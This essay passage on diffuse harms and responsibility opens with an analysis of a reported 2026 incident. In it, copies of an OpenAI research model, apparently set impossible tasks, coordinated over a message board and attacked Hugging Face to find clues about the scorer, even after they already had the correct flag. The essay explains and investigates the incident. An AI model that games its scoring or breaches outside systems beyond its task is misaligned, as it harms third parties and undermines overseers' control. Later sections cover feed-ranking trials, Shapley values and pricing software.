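The terms of the independent investigation also tended to keep attention on the model. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, how effective the safeguards were and how well the company responded. So the public has detailed independent evidence about the copies' reasoning, but much of what it knows about the human decisions comes from OpenAI. That could change in court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California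 sued on 16 November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards and at least 80 incidents. No court has yet tested these claims, and who is liable is a separate question.

The essay is less convincing about the network connection. OpenAI says it meant to keep the tests off the internet, but it gave the copies a storage service that was itself connected. Providing that service was a human decision, and apparently a poor one, but it wasn't a decision to test the model online.

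Knowing about human decisions also isn't enough to predict what the copies would do next. Someone who knew on 10 July about every choice OpenAI had made could have predicted trouble. They would also have needed to know the copies' goals and misunderstandings to predict that copies which already had the right flag would search Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. Asking about goals is compatible with the essay's question about human decisions, because OpenAI's training helped make the copies so persistent. A commenter on Cotra's essay similarly doubts that "rogue agency" is the best description of a system that was trying very hard to complete its task, but such a system is still an agent in the goal-directed sense, whether or not it has gone rogue.

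### Telling the descriptions apart

Speed and number explain why no one could read the copies' messages and files as they arrived, which the copies' goals and OpenAI's decisions don't explain by themselves. There were more than 70,000 in about five days, or one every six seconds. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf says that the number of simultaneous attempts helped to show that this wasn't an ordinary human attack. But speed doesn't explain why the copies chose Hugging Face.

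| Description | What it explains best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and beliefs | Why copies that had the right flag kept going | Why some took risks for others |
| Shared messages | Why hundreds changed course within hours | Why copies first looked for help |
| Speed and number | Why people couldn't keep up | Why the copies attacked Hugging Face |
| Company decisions | Why the copies had impossible tasks and few safeguards | What a copy would do when it met an obstacle |

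The descriptions may therefore answer different questions, but they also predict different results if someone repeats the test with one change. Suppose OpenAI convinced the copies that the scorer checks only the flag. If the copies wanted to pass, those with the flag should submit it and stop. If they kept attacking Hugging Face, habit or loyalty to the group would be a better explanation. If OpenAI instead removed the message board and single copies still got as far, the group would matter less than it seems.

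One could also give copies credit for reporting that a task is impossible. If the attacks then stopped, the company's scoring rule would explain them better than anything peculiar to the model. Running different models under identical conditions would help show how much depended on the research model. Its 95% share of the attackers doesn't show this, because the share also depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI started.

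According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to establish whether a model would have behaved worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Outside researchers can't currently run such experiments on the research model that mattered most in the July attack, because OpenAI deactivated it afterwards. Wijk and colleagues could study its transcripts but couldn't ask it new questions.

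## How a diffuse effect is measured and divided among its causes

Feeds and pricing programs are easier to study than the Hugging Face attack because they keep running and researchers can compare people or places with and without them. These comparisons can show how large a diffuse effect is. Dividing the effect among its causes is a separate problem, and more data doesn't always solve it.

### The comparison with a world without the system

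Someone who says that a feed ranker made a woman angrier is comparing how angry she is with how angry she would have been without it. In symbols, the ranker's effect on person $i$ is

$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

where $Y_i(1)$ is her anger if she uses the ranked feed and $Y_i(0)$ is her anger if she doesn't. Nobody can observe both for the same week. Researchers get around this by assigning many people at random to one feed or the other. The two groups are then alike on average in other respects, so the difference between their average anger estimates the average effect. It says little about individuals. If the average rises by 2 points, everyone may have moved by 2, or one person in ten may have moved by 20.

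"Without the ranker" also needs a definition. The woman could see posts in chronological order, a ranking that leaves out hostile posts, or no feed at all. Some trials seem to contradict each other only because they used different comparisons.

### Trials on Facebook, Instagram and X

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially changed the political content these users saw and led them to use the platforms less. But the academics detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

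In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how many hostile political posts people saw, because they thought replacing the whole feed was too blunt a test. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The study didn't need X's cooperation, because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and a post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start.

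The 1,256 people who completed the trial in the summer of 2024 were all Democrats or Republicans. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra hostile posts to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

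People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. They took the final measurement the day after the trial, so the comparison applies to the size of the shifts, not to how long they last. Anger moved by about 5 points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but the final survey showed no significant effect on emotions.

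One treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%, yet feelings shifted by about the same amount. Perhaps a few extra hostile posts affect feelings more than the removal of many familiar ones. But the uncertainty intervals are wide enough that the effect could also be proportional to exposure, so it would be rash to calculate an effect per post.

The trial found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they shared posts. This is only weak evidence that a platform could demote hostile posts without losing engagement. LinkedIn's new ranker raised time spent by 2.10%, and a trial of 1,256 people whose use of X varies widely could easily miss a change of that size.

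Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid people to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before the study, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

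| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on engagement and on the three kinds of political opinion. Switching it off had no statistically significant effects at the usual 5% level.

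The most likely explanation is that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. It showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed, and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those already on the ranked feed kept following the same accounts after they left it, so they continued to see many of the same posts. This could also explain why the 2020 study found no effect. Measuring a ranker's influence by switching it off can miss effects that persist afterwards.

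However, participants had chosen their initial feeds, and people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may react differently to a ranked one. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

The two trials on X also differed on hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues shifted it, but X's algorithm did not. These results are compatible because the first trial shows what a ranker can do to people's feelings when someone sets it to promote or demote hostile posts, while the second shows what X's ranker did in the summer of 2023.

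### Effects that pass between users

All these trials changed the feeds of a small number of people and left the rest of the platform as it was. This is a problem if one person's feed affects what other people see.

Suppose a platform introduces a ranker that favours hostile posts. Reading its feed makes a viewer 1 degree colder towards the other party. Once everyone has the new ranker, people who post also learn that hostility does well, and their harsher posts make every viewer another 3 degrees colder, whichever ranker she has. Let $Y(z, \pi)$ be a viewer's average warmth, where $z$ is 1 if she has the new ranker and 0 if she doesn't, and $\pi$ is the share of all users who have it. An ordinary trial measures

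$$Y(1, \pi) - Y(0, \pi)$$

which is −1 degree here. The effect of introducing the ranker everywhere is

$$Y(1, 1) - Y(0, 0)$$

which is −4 degrees. Enlarging the trial to half of all users wouldn't help. People might post more harshly, but both groups would read those posts, so the difference between the groups would still be 1 degree.

In the trials on X, participants with a chronological feed still read posts by people who were writing for an audience that mostly used the ranked feed. The trials therefore couldn't show what those people would have written if X had never ranked posts.

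Ordinary trials can also overstate an effect. If Instagram gave a random 1% of candle sellers a better position in the feed, those sellers might sell 10% more candles, mostly at the expense of the other 99%. If it tried to give every seller a better position, nobody would move up, and total sales might stay the same.

One remedy is to change the feed for whole towns or communities and compare them with others. This works if people mostly interact with others in the same community, but online they often don't. This design also leaves researchers with perhaps fifty communities to compare instead of millions of users, which makes small effects harder to detect. The trial has to last long enough for people who post to change their habits.

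### Performative power

Piccardi and colleagues showed what someone *could* do with X's feed. Moritz Hardt and colleagues have proposed a general measure of this ability, which they call performative power. The measure comes from the study of predictions that change what they predict, as when a traffic app predicts that a road will be quiet and sends so many drivers down it that it fills up. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, discusses how the measure might inform antitrust investigations.

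Performative power is the most that a platform could shift its users' behaviour or data, on average, by choosing a different action. Let $U$ be the set of users and $F$ the set of actions that the platform could take. Let $z(u)$ be user $u$'s data as things stand, and $z_f(u)$ her data if the platform took action $f$. Then

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z(u), z_f(u))\big]$$

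where $d$ measures how far apart two sets of data are, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, and "sup" picks out the largest value that any action could reach or approach.

For example, suppose three people each watch videos for 30 minutes a day, and the platform could introduce either of two new rankings. With ranking A they would watch for 40, 20 and 30 minutes, which are shifts of 10, 10 and 0 minutes, or 6.7 on average. With ranking B they would each watch for 33 minutes, a shift of 3. The platform's performative power over viewing time is the larger of these averages, 6.7 minutes. A trial that only compared average viewing times would show no effect from ranking A, because the gain and the loss cancel out.

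Trials can still put a minimum on performative power, because the average size of people's shifts can't be smaller than the shift in their average. X could insert hostile posts just as the browser extension did, so if the estimate of 2.48 degrees is right, X's performative power over how such users feel about the other party is at least that large.

A platform with great performative power may never use it, so the measure doesn't show what the platform has caused. The measure also depends on which actions one includes. Meta could change the weights in Instagram's formula, but it could also close the app, which would shift people's behaviour far more. To compare two platforms, an investigator has to consider similar actions for both, over similar periods.

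### How many cases are due to the system?

Some effects are a matter of yes or no. A person catches a cold or doesn't, and a bank grants a loan or refuses it. If the risk is $p_0$ without some exposure and $p_1$ with it, the share of cases among exposed people that are due to the exposure is

$$1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

Epidemiologists use the attributable fraction to measure the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbours' risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If Joe has 1,000 neighbours, about 300 will catch a cold, and about 200 would have caught one anyway. The insecticide therefore accounts for about 100 of the 300 colds, an attributable fraction of 1 − 20/30, or one third.

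This doesn't mean Joe caused a third of any particular neighbour's cold. If his neighbour Glenn catches one, either he would have caught it without the spraying or he wouldn't, and there is at most a one in three chance that he wouldn't. Even that chance depends on which group we compare him with. The fraction might be a half among neighbours over seventy and a tenth among gardeners, and Glenn might belong to both groups.

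The calculation also assumes that the insecticide never protects anyone. Suppose it gave colds to 150 people who would have escaped them and spared 50 who would have caught them. There would still be 300 colds instead of 200, so the attributable fraction would still be one third, but the spraying would have caused half of the colds. The attributable fraction therefore gives the share of extra cases, which can be smaller than the share the exposure caused.

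Gauthier and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation for a feed. Of the people they moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one, 25.2% considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The attributable fraction is 1 − 19.6/25.2, or about 22%. This estimate is very uncertain. If the 19.6% is treated as exact, the confidence interval for the difference puts the fraction between about 4% and 34%. No one could identify which people held this opinion because of the feed.

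Many diffuse effects would be much smaller for each person. If a feed raised the risk of insomnia from 10% to 10.1% among 100 million users, it would add 100,000 cases, but the attributable fraction would be only about 1%. Every user with insomnia could reasonably say that the feed probably had nothing to do with their case.

Attributable fractions can add up to more than 100%. If an illness occurs only in people exposed to both of two chemicals, removing either chemical would prevent every case. Each chemical then has an attributable fraction of 100%, so the fractions can't serve as shares of a total.

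### When no single cause makes a difference

The opposite problem arises when there are more causes than are needed to produce the effect. Suppose a city has eleven large landlords, and rents rise across the city if at least six of them use pricing software. If exactly six use it, each one's use is necessary for the rise. If all eleven use it, no single landlord's use is necessary, because the other ten are enough. Under a test that counts a landlord as a cause only if rents would not have risen without its software, none of the eleven is a cause, although together they caused the whole rise.

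Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem with votes. If a candidate wins 6 to 5, each of his voters made the difference, but if he wins 11 to 0, none did. Chockler and Halpern observe that people then call the cause "somewhat 'diffuse'". They use an earlier definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl, under which a factor can be a cause if it would make a difference once some other things were changed. If five of the eleven voters had chosen the rival, the vote would have been 6 to 5 and each of the remaining six would have been decisive. Any of the eleven could be among those six, so each is a cause.

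*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this definition with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Any six of the eleven votes are enough to win, and each vote is necessary to a set of six that contains it, so all eleven are also causes under the NESS test.

Counting something as a cause doesn't say how much it mattered. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of responsibility*. If $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before a factor became decisive, its degree is

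$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and a factor that isn't a cause at all has degree 0. In the vote of 6 to 5, nothing needs to change, so each of the winner's voters has degree 1. In the vote of 11 to 0, five others must change, so each has degree 1/6. If the vote were 1,001 to 0, each would have degree 1/501.

Despite its name, "degree of responsibility" measures causation. It leaves out intentions, and Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, based on what the person knew. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

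The degree of responsibility measures how close a factor came to being decisive, but it doesn't divide the effect into shares that add up to 1. The degrees total 6 for the six winning voters in the 6–5 vote and 11/6 for the eleven voters in the unanimous vote.

The result also depends on how much detail the description includes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and shatters it. If the description includes only who threw, each throw has degree 1/2, because Suzy's would have been decisive if Billy hadn't thrown, and vice versa. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw isn't a cause at all, and Suzy's has degree 1 unless we exclude cases in which Billy's accurate throw misses. The same difficulty arises when two pricing programs each raise rents in response to the same vacancy report, since the result may depend on whether the records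 show which program raised rents first.

### The Shapley value

Game theorists divide a total into shares that add up to it using a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Contributors join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the total when it joins. That credit may depend on who has already joined, so each contributor's share is its average credit over every possible order.

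If $N$ is the set of $n$ contributors and $v(S)$ is the size of the effect when only the contributors in $S$ are present, the Shapley value of contributor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the contributors in $S$ arrive before $i$. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole effect, contributors that play interchangeable parts get equal shares, a contributor that never changes the effect gets nothing, and a contributor's share of the sum of two effects is the sum of its shares of each.

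The three approaches give different results for the votes, treating the winner's voters as the contributors. The table shows what each of them receives.

| | Vote of 6 to 5 | Vote of 11 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Would he have lost without this vote? | 1 (yes) | 0 (no) |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/6 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/11 |

Chockler and Halpern mention the Shapley value for a case where their own measure seems too coarse. The only voter in an election and a majority voter in a 100 to 99 result both have a degree of responsibility of 1, but the majority voter may feel that she shares responsibility for the outcome with 99 others. Her Shapley value is 1/100, while the lone voter's is 1.

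Equal shares can be hard to accept when contributions are unequal. Chockler and Halpern imagine that one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although by their own definition it should be 1, since the porch would have held if either load had been missing. The Shapley value is also 1/2 each, because both loads were necessary. Many people would want the first person to get a larger share, and Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights for such cases. But someone then has to decide that pounds are the right measure of contribution.

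### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Petrol stations are the most useful real case because they compete in small local markets that researchers can compare. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses the prices of every petrol station in Germany from January 2016 to December 2018. Software that learns how to set prices became widely available there in 2017.

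No public record shows which stations bought the pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, mostly in the middle of 2017.

Adopters might also have had more ambitious managers, who would have raised margins anyway. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters can help its stations pay for software. This works if the brand's decision affects a station's margin only through the software. It would fail if headquarters had also told its stations to stop offering discounts.

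In markets with two stations, the margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, when both adopted the software, but didn't change when only one did. Margins also didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode, which counts against the idea that the brands had told all their stations to charge more.

The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, which is consistent with their needing time to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but not more likely to follow a price rise. A station gains little from a price cut if it expects its rival to match every cut immediately, so prices can stay high without any agreement between the owners.

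The main result held when the method changed. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises a later analysis that used four signs of adoption and classified only about 20% of stations as adopters. The estimated rise in margins was about 15% on average, compared with 9% in the earlier draft, and almost 40% in markets where every station had adopted. In the version that Assad and colleagues published in 2024, margins in markets with two or three stations rise only if every station adopts. The data end in 2018, though, so they cover an older generation of software.

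A trial on single stations would have missed this effect. Someone who gave the software to one station in each of a hundred two-station markets, where the rival didn't have it, would have found no rise in margins and might have concluded that the software was harmless.

Suppose we want to divide the 3.2 cents between two stations, A and B. The rise would not have happened without either station's software, so the without-X test assigns the whole 3.2 cents to each. That makes 6.4 cents in total, twice the actual rise. Each station's degree of responsibility is 1. The Shapley value averages what each station adds over the two possible orders of adoption. In each order, the first station to adopt adds nothing and the second adds 3.2 cents, so each station's average is 1.6 cents, or half the rise.

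The shares would change if one station's software could raise prices by itself. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* presents a theoretical model in which all firms can charge more, without colluding, after just one adopts better pricing technology. Suppose A's software alone raised the margin by 2 cents, B's alone by nothing, and both together by 3.2. If A adopts first, it adds 2 cents and B adds 1.2. If B adopts first, it adds nothing and A adds 3.2. A's Shapley value is then 2.6 cents and B's is 0.6. Calculating these shares requires knowing what each station's software would do alone, even in a market where both have adopted it.

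### Who counts as a contributor, and compared with what?

The seller of the software that stations A and B use may also have contributed to the rise. So may Germany's rule that stations report price changes in real time, which helps drivers find cheap petrol but also gives pricing programs a constant supply of data about rivals. If all of these were necessary for the rise, the Shapley value divides it equally among however many contributors one lists.

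| Contributors listed | Share of each | Combined share of the two stations |
|---|---|---|
| The two stations | 1.6 cents | 3.2 cents |
| The stations and one software vendor | 1.07 cents | 2.13 cents |
| The stations, the vendor and the reporting rule | 0.8 cents | 1.6 cents |

The stations' combined share falls by half, although nothing about the market has changed. The shares also depend on how many systems one counts, so the problem of individuation returns here. With the reporting rule left out, a single vendor's share is 1.07 cents. If each station had its own vendor, and both stations and both vendors were necessary, the vendors' combined share would be 1.6 cents. Clark and Ershov note that nobody could observe which software the German stations used, and that regulators would need to know whether rivals shared it.

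The American Antitrust Institute (2025) describes several US lawsuits over rental housing, hotels and health insurance payments. The plaintiffs allege that competitors gave private data to a central pricing provider and accepted the prices it recommended. If the allegations are true, a list of causes that included only the competitors would omit the provider that linked them.

A voter's degree also depends on the baseline someone chooses. In the vote of 11 to 0, each voter had degree 1/6 because the alternative was to vote for the rival. If the only alternative had been to stay home, ten others would have had to stay home before the remaining vote became decisive, and each voter's degree would have been 1/11.

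Pricing software has several possible baselines too. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) compares three arrangements in a laboratory experiment. Some participants set prices themselves, some can adopt an algorithm whose advice they can override, and some can adopt one only if they let it make every pricing decision. Comparing full delegation with human pricing gives the effect of the whole arrangement, and comparing it with the advisory version gives the effect of losing the power to override. The second comparison also matters outside the laboratory, because Clark and Ershov report that, according to software developers, most firms that adopt such programs let them run without human intervention.

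People often use what is normal as the baseline. What they consider normal is known to affect what they call a cause, and Halpern discusses a refined definition of causation that allows for this. When few stations used pricing software, it was natural to ask what the software had added. If nearly all use it, someone might instead see the last owner who sets prices by hand as the unusual factor and credit her with keeping local prices low.

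Even with an agreed list and baseline, the Shapley value requires an estimate of the effect for every combination of contributors. Two stations have four combinations, and German markets provided examples of all four, but twenty contributors have 1,048,576. A feed's weights, metrics, advertisers and users have occurred in only a few combinations, so anyone calculating their shares has to estimate most of the effects with a model.

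A regulator that only wants to lower prices may not need to know each cause's share. In the German two-station markets, the estimates imply that persuading either station to give up the software would remove the whole 3.2 cents, so the without-X test gives the right answer for this purpose. In the city where all eleven landlords use pricing software and six are enough to raise rents, the regulator would have to persuade six to give it up. In both cases, it would also have to check that prices fall afterwards. Owners who have learnt that undercutting doesn't pay may still avoid it after the software is gone, just as people who left X's ranked feed kept following accounts they had followed while using it.

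## Who answers for diffuse effects

Working out how much pricing software raised prices doesn't settle who should answer for the rise. One way of dividing the rise attributes half to each of two neighbouring petrol stations, but neither owner necessarily knew what the other had installed. Two well-known arguments, one about the number of people involved and the other about machines that learn, suggest that nobody may end up answering for effects like this.

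### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made the first argument in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper she co-wrote, apply it to systems that learn from data. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone is to blame for a harm if she did something faulty and thereby helped to cause the harm.
2. When many people build a system, those whose work led most directly to a harm are often not those who made the decisions.
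3. So it may be unclear who is to blame, and nobody steps forward to answer for the harm.

Nissenbaum found "many hands", or many contributors, at four levels. No one person in a company makes every decision about its software, and separate teams write separate parts of it. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of them depend on hardware. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning involves still more contributors. A small lender might take a large company's general-purpose model, adjust it on the lender's own records and use it to assess borrowers. If the model is biased, the large company may be at fault for not stating the model's limits, or the lender for ignoring them, or both.

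This argument shows that culprits can be hard to find, but not that there are none. Cooper and colleagues call tracing such harms an addressable technical challenge. Records make the tracing much easier. Instagram's engineers test every term in the ranking formula, so Meta could presumably look up who added a term and what they knew about its effects. Nobody keeps comparable records for a whole city's rents.

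When many people contribute to an effect, it can also be unclear to whom anyone should answer. Suppose a credit model makes more mistakes about people under 25. Everyone under 25 runs a higher risk, but the lender wrongly refuses only some of them. The lender could owe an explanation to the whole group or only to those it refused.

Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability. Software companies disclaim liability in the terms customers accept. People also blame the computer, which she compared with blaming the bullet for a shooting. And they excuse errors as "bugs" that no complex program can avoid. Machine learning makes this last excuse sound more plausible, because every model has an error rate. A lender that expects to wrongly refuse one applicant in 10,000 can call each wrong refusal an expected error, but the lender chose to accept that rate.

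Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies the four barriers to a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The US Food and Drug Administration later changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment. Reporting is a useful remedy for diffuse effects too, because someone who collects all the reports may easily see a pattern that no single hospital or tenant can.

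### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), doesn't need many people for his argument. It would work for a machine with one maker and one operator:

1. We can justly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it.
2. Having enough control requires being able to predict what the machine will do.
3. A machine that changes its own rules while in use can do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted.
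4. So such a machine can do things for which we can't justly hold anyone responsible.

With ordinary machines, Matthias thinks, the operating manual divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the user. Someone who burns down her house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. He then imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

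Matthias also mentions that the manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually keep overall waiting times to a minimum. This matters more for diffuse effects than he suggests, because they are usually a matter of averages and totals. The manufacturer can't predict one bad half hour, but it may know a good deal about the average. Similarly, LinkedIn can't predict what its ranker will show one member on a given day, but it did measure how much time the ranker added across all the members in its tests. So the control that Matthias finds missing for single events may be present for the total, at least once somebody has measured the total.

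The two arguments can also apply together. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that what an AI agent does may depend on a company's standing instructions, a user's request, the model's own output, and what tools and other agents return. Even a single run of one program can therefore have many contributors.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four kinds, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) sets out in a table. The first arises when nobody can fairly be blamed, the second when nobody can explain a decision to the people it affects, and the third when no public body explains it to citizens. The fourth arises when nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent a harm. Diffuse effects seem especially prone to this fourth kind, because each contributor sees only a small part of them.

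### Does the gap matter?

*The Accountability Horizon* calls those who think the gap can't be closed "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can cope "deflationists". Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is close to the deflationists. He thinks nobody has shown when gaps arise or why they would be worrying, though he doesn't deny that they could exist.

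Königs imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted this accident, but she is plainly to blame because she took no care. The vehicle's autonomy doesn't excuse carelessness, let alone malice. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only if everyone involved took due care, and he asks believers in the gap to describe such cases.

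The usual worry about gaps is that people will stop being careful if nobody can fairly blame them. Königs replies that careless people are still blameworthy, so people still have this reason to be careful. He adds that it may be fair to make someone pay for damage even when she isn't to blame for it.

Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, thinks it makes no sense to accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem, just as a calamity that bothers nobody makes no sense. He also argues that no engineer can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous robot does. He compares such a robot to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys who may decide to fly off in their own direction.

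The first argument depends too much on the word "gap". Nobody is to blame for the shaking in an earthquake, and this isn't a flaw in how we assign blame. The second argument depends on a very strong sense of autonomy, something like free will, in which the robot's actions have no causal link to its makers. Feed rankers and pricing programs don't have that autonomy, since they behave differently when someone changes their metrics. If police officers did carry such revolvers, we would blame whoever issued them. Champagne suggests that people should answer for releasing autonomous robots, so in practice his view is fairly close to Königs's.

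Königs's argument is weaker when many parties jointly produce an effect, the "problem of many hands" that he sets aside. In the city with eleven large landlords, rents rise if at least six use pricing software. Each landlord could choose a well-tested program, check its recommendations and treat its own tenants decently. None would be careless by the usual standards, but rents would still rise. Königs could reply that continuing to use the software is careless once the effect is known. But if all eleven use it, no landlord can bring rents down by giving it up alone, so it's hard to say what due care would require.

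### Holding every contributor fully responsible

One response is to stop looking for a fault. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) considers networks of people, programs and organisations whose separate actions are neither good nor bad but together produce something good or bad. For example, it is unremarkable for one landlord to accept a recommended rent, but if landlords across a city do so, they may price out its nurses.

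*Faultless responsibility* proposes giving full moral responsibility, by default, to every member of the network that was causally relevant to the outcome, whatever its intentions. The default can give way for good reason. This resembles strict liability in law, where someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however carefully she built the cage. The aim is to give everyone in the network a reason to watch what it does.

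In this sense of responsibility, each of the eleven landlords would be fully responsible, and so would the vendor. None of them could reduce their responsibility by pointing to the others. This avoids a problem with dividing an effect into shares, where each added contributor reduces everyone else's portion.

But *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) asks whether contributors have the foresight and power that blame ordinarily requires. The objection is serious for feeds, because a user who once clicked on an argument helped train the ranker, and so by default she is fully responsible for the quarrels of millions of strangers. Floridi can answer that this responsibility isn't blame, or that the default should give way in her case. If it isn't blame, we still need to know what she must do about it. If the default gives way for everyone who had little power or foresight,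 then responsibility depends mostly on power and foresight, and we might as well use them to assign it from the start.

### Responsibility for an unjust structure

*Responsibility for Justice*, by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, was published in 2011, after her death. It opens with a single mother called Sandy, who has to move because a developer is buying her building. She can't find a flat she can afford near her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat further out, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance. Sandy and her children may become homeless, although everyone she dealt with obeyed the law and some were kind to her.

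Young called this *structural injustice*. It happens when many people pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and together they put some people in danger of deprivation while others gain. She thought it a mistake to look for a guilty party in such cases. Courts need what she called the liability model, which holds wrongdoers responsible for what they did. For structural injustice she proposed a *social connection model*, in which everyone who takes part in the structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can fulfill it only by acting together.

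Young suggested that people consider four things when deciding how much to do: how much power they have over the structure, how much they benefit from it, what interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that could act. If pricing programs are raising a city's rents, the vendor has the most power and the landlords benefit. Tenants have the strongest interest in change. On Young's account even they share the responsibility, though a tenants' union can do more than a single tenant.

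This fits diffuse effects better than the other proposals in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to trace who caused how much. It also fits AI agents that work for different owners. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. The further agents move from a setting that one organisation runs, the more the remedies depend on shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action.

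Martha Nussbaum raised the main difficulty in her foreword to Young's book. Suppose a landlord had a responsibility this year to help change how the city's landlords set rents, and did nothing. Nussbaum thought that next year we should say it was at fault. Otherwise, people could ignore their responsibility every year and never be guilty of anything. Young worried that blame makes people defensive and less willing to work together. She may have been right, but that is a reason to blame sparingly and doesn't show that the landlord is blameless. The two views seem compatible if responsibility for the future turns into blame once someone has known about a problem and been able to help, but has done nothing for long enough.

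### Sanctioning the system itself

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, consider a case in which there may be no person left to hold responsible. An AI agent earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms somebody. Another agent's owner might be hiding behind a chain of shell companies.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign as it finds useful. A society could make an AI system liable to penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. The paper cites maritime law as a precedent. Because a ship can do great damage while its owner is in another country, claimants can sue the ship itself, and a court can arrest it and sell it to pay them.

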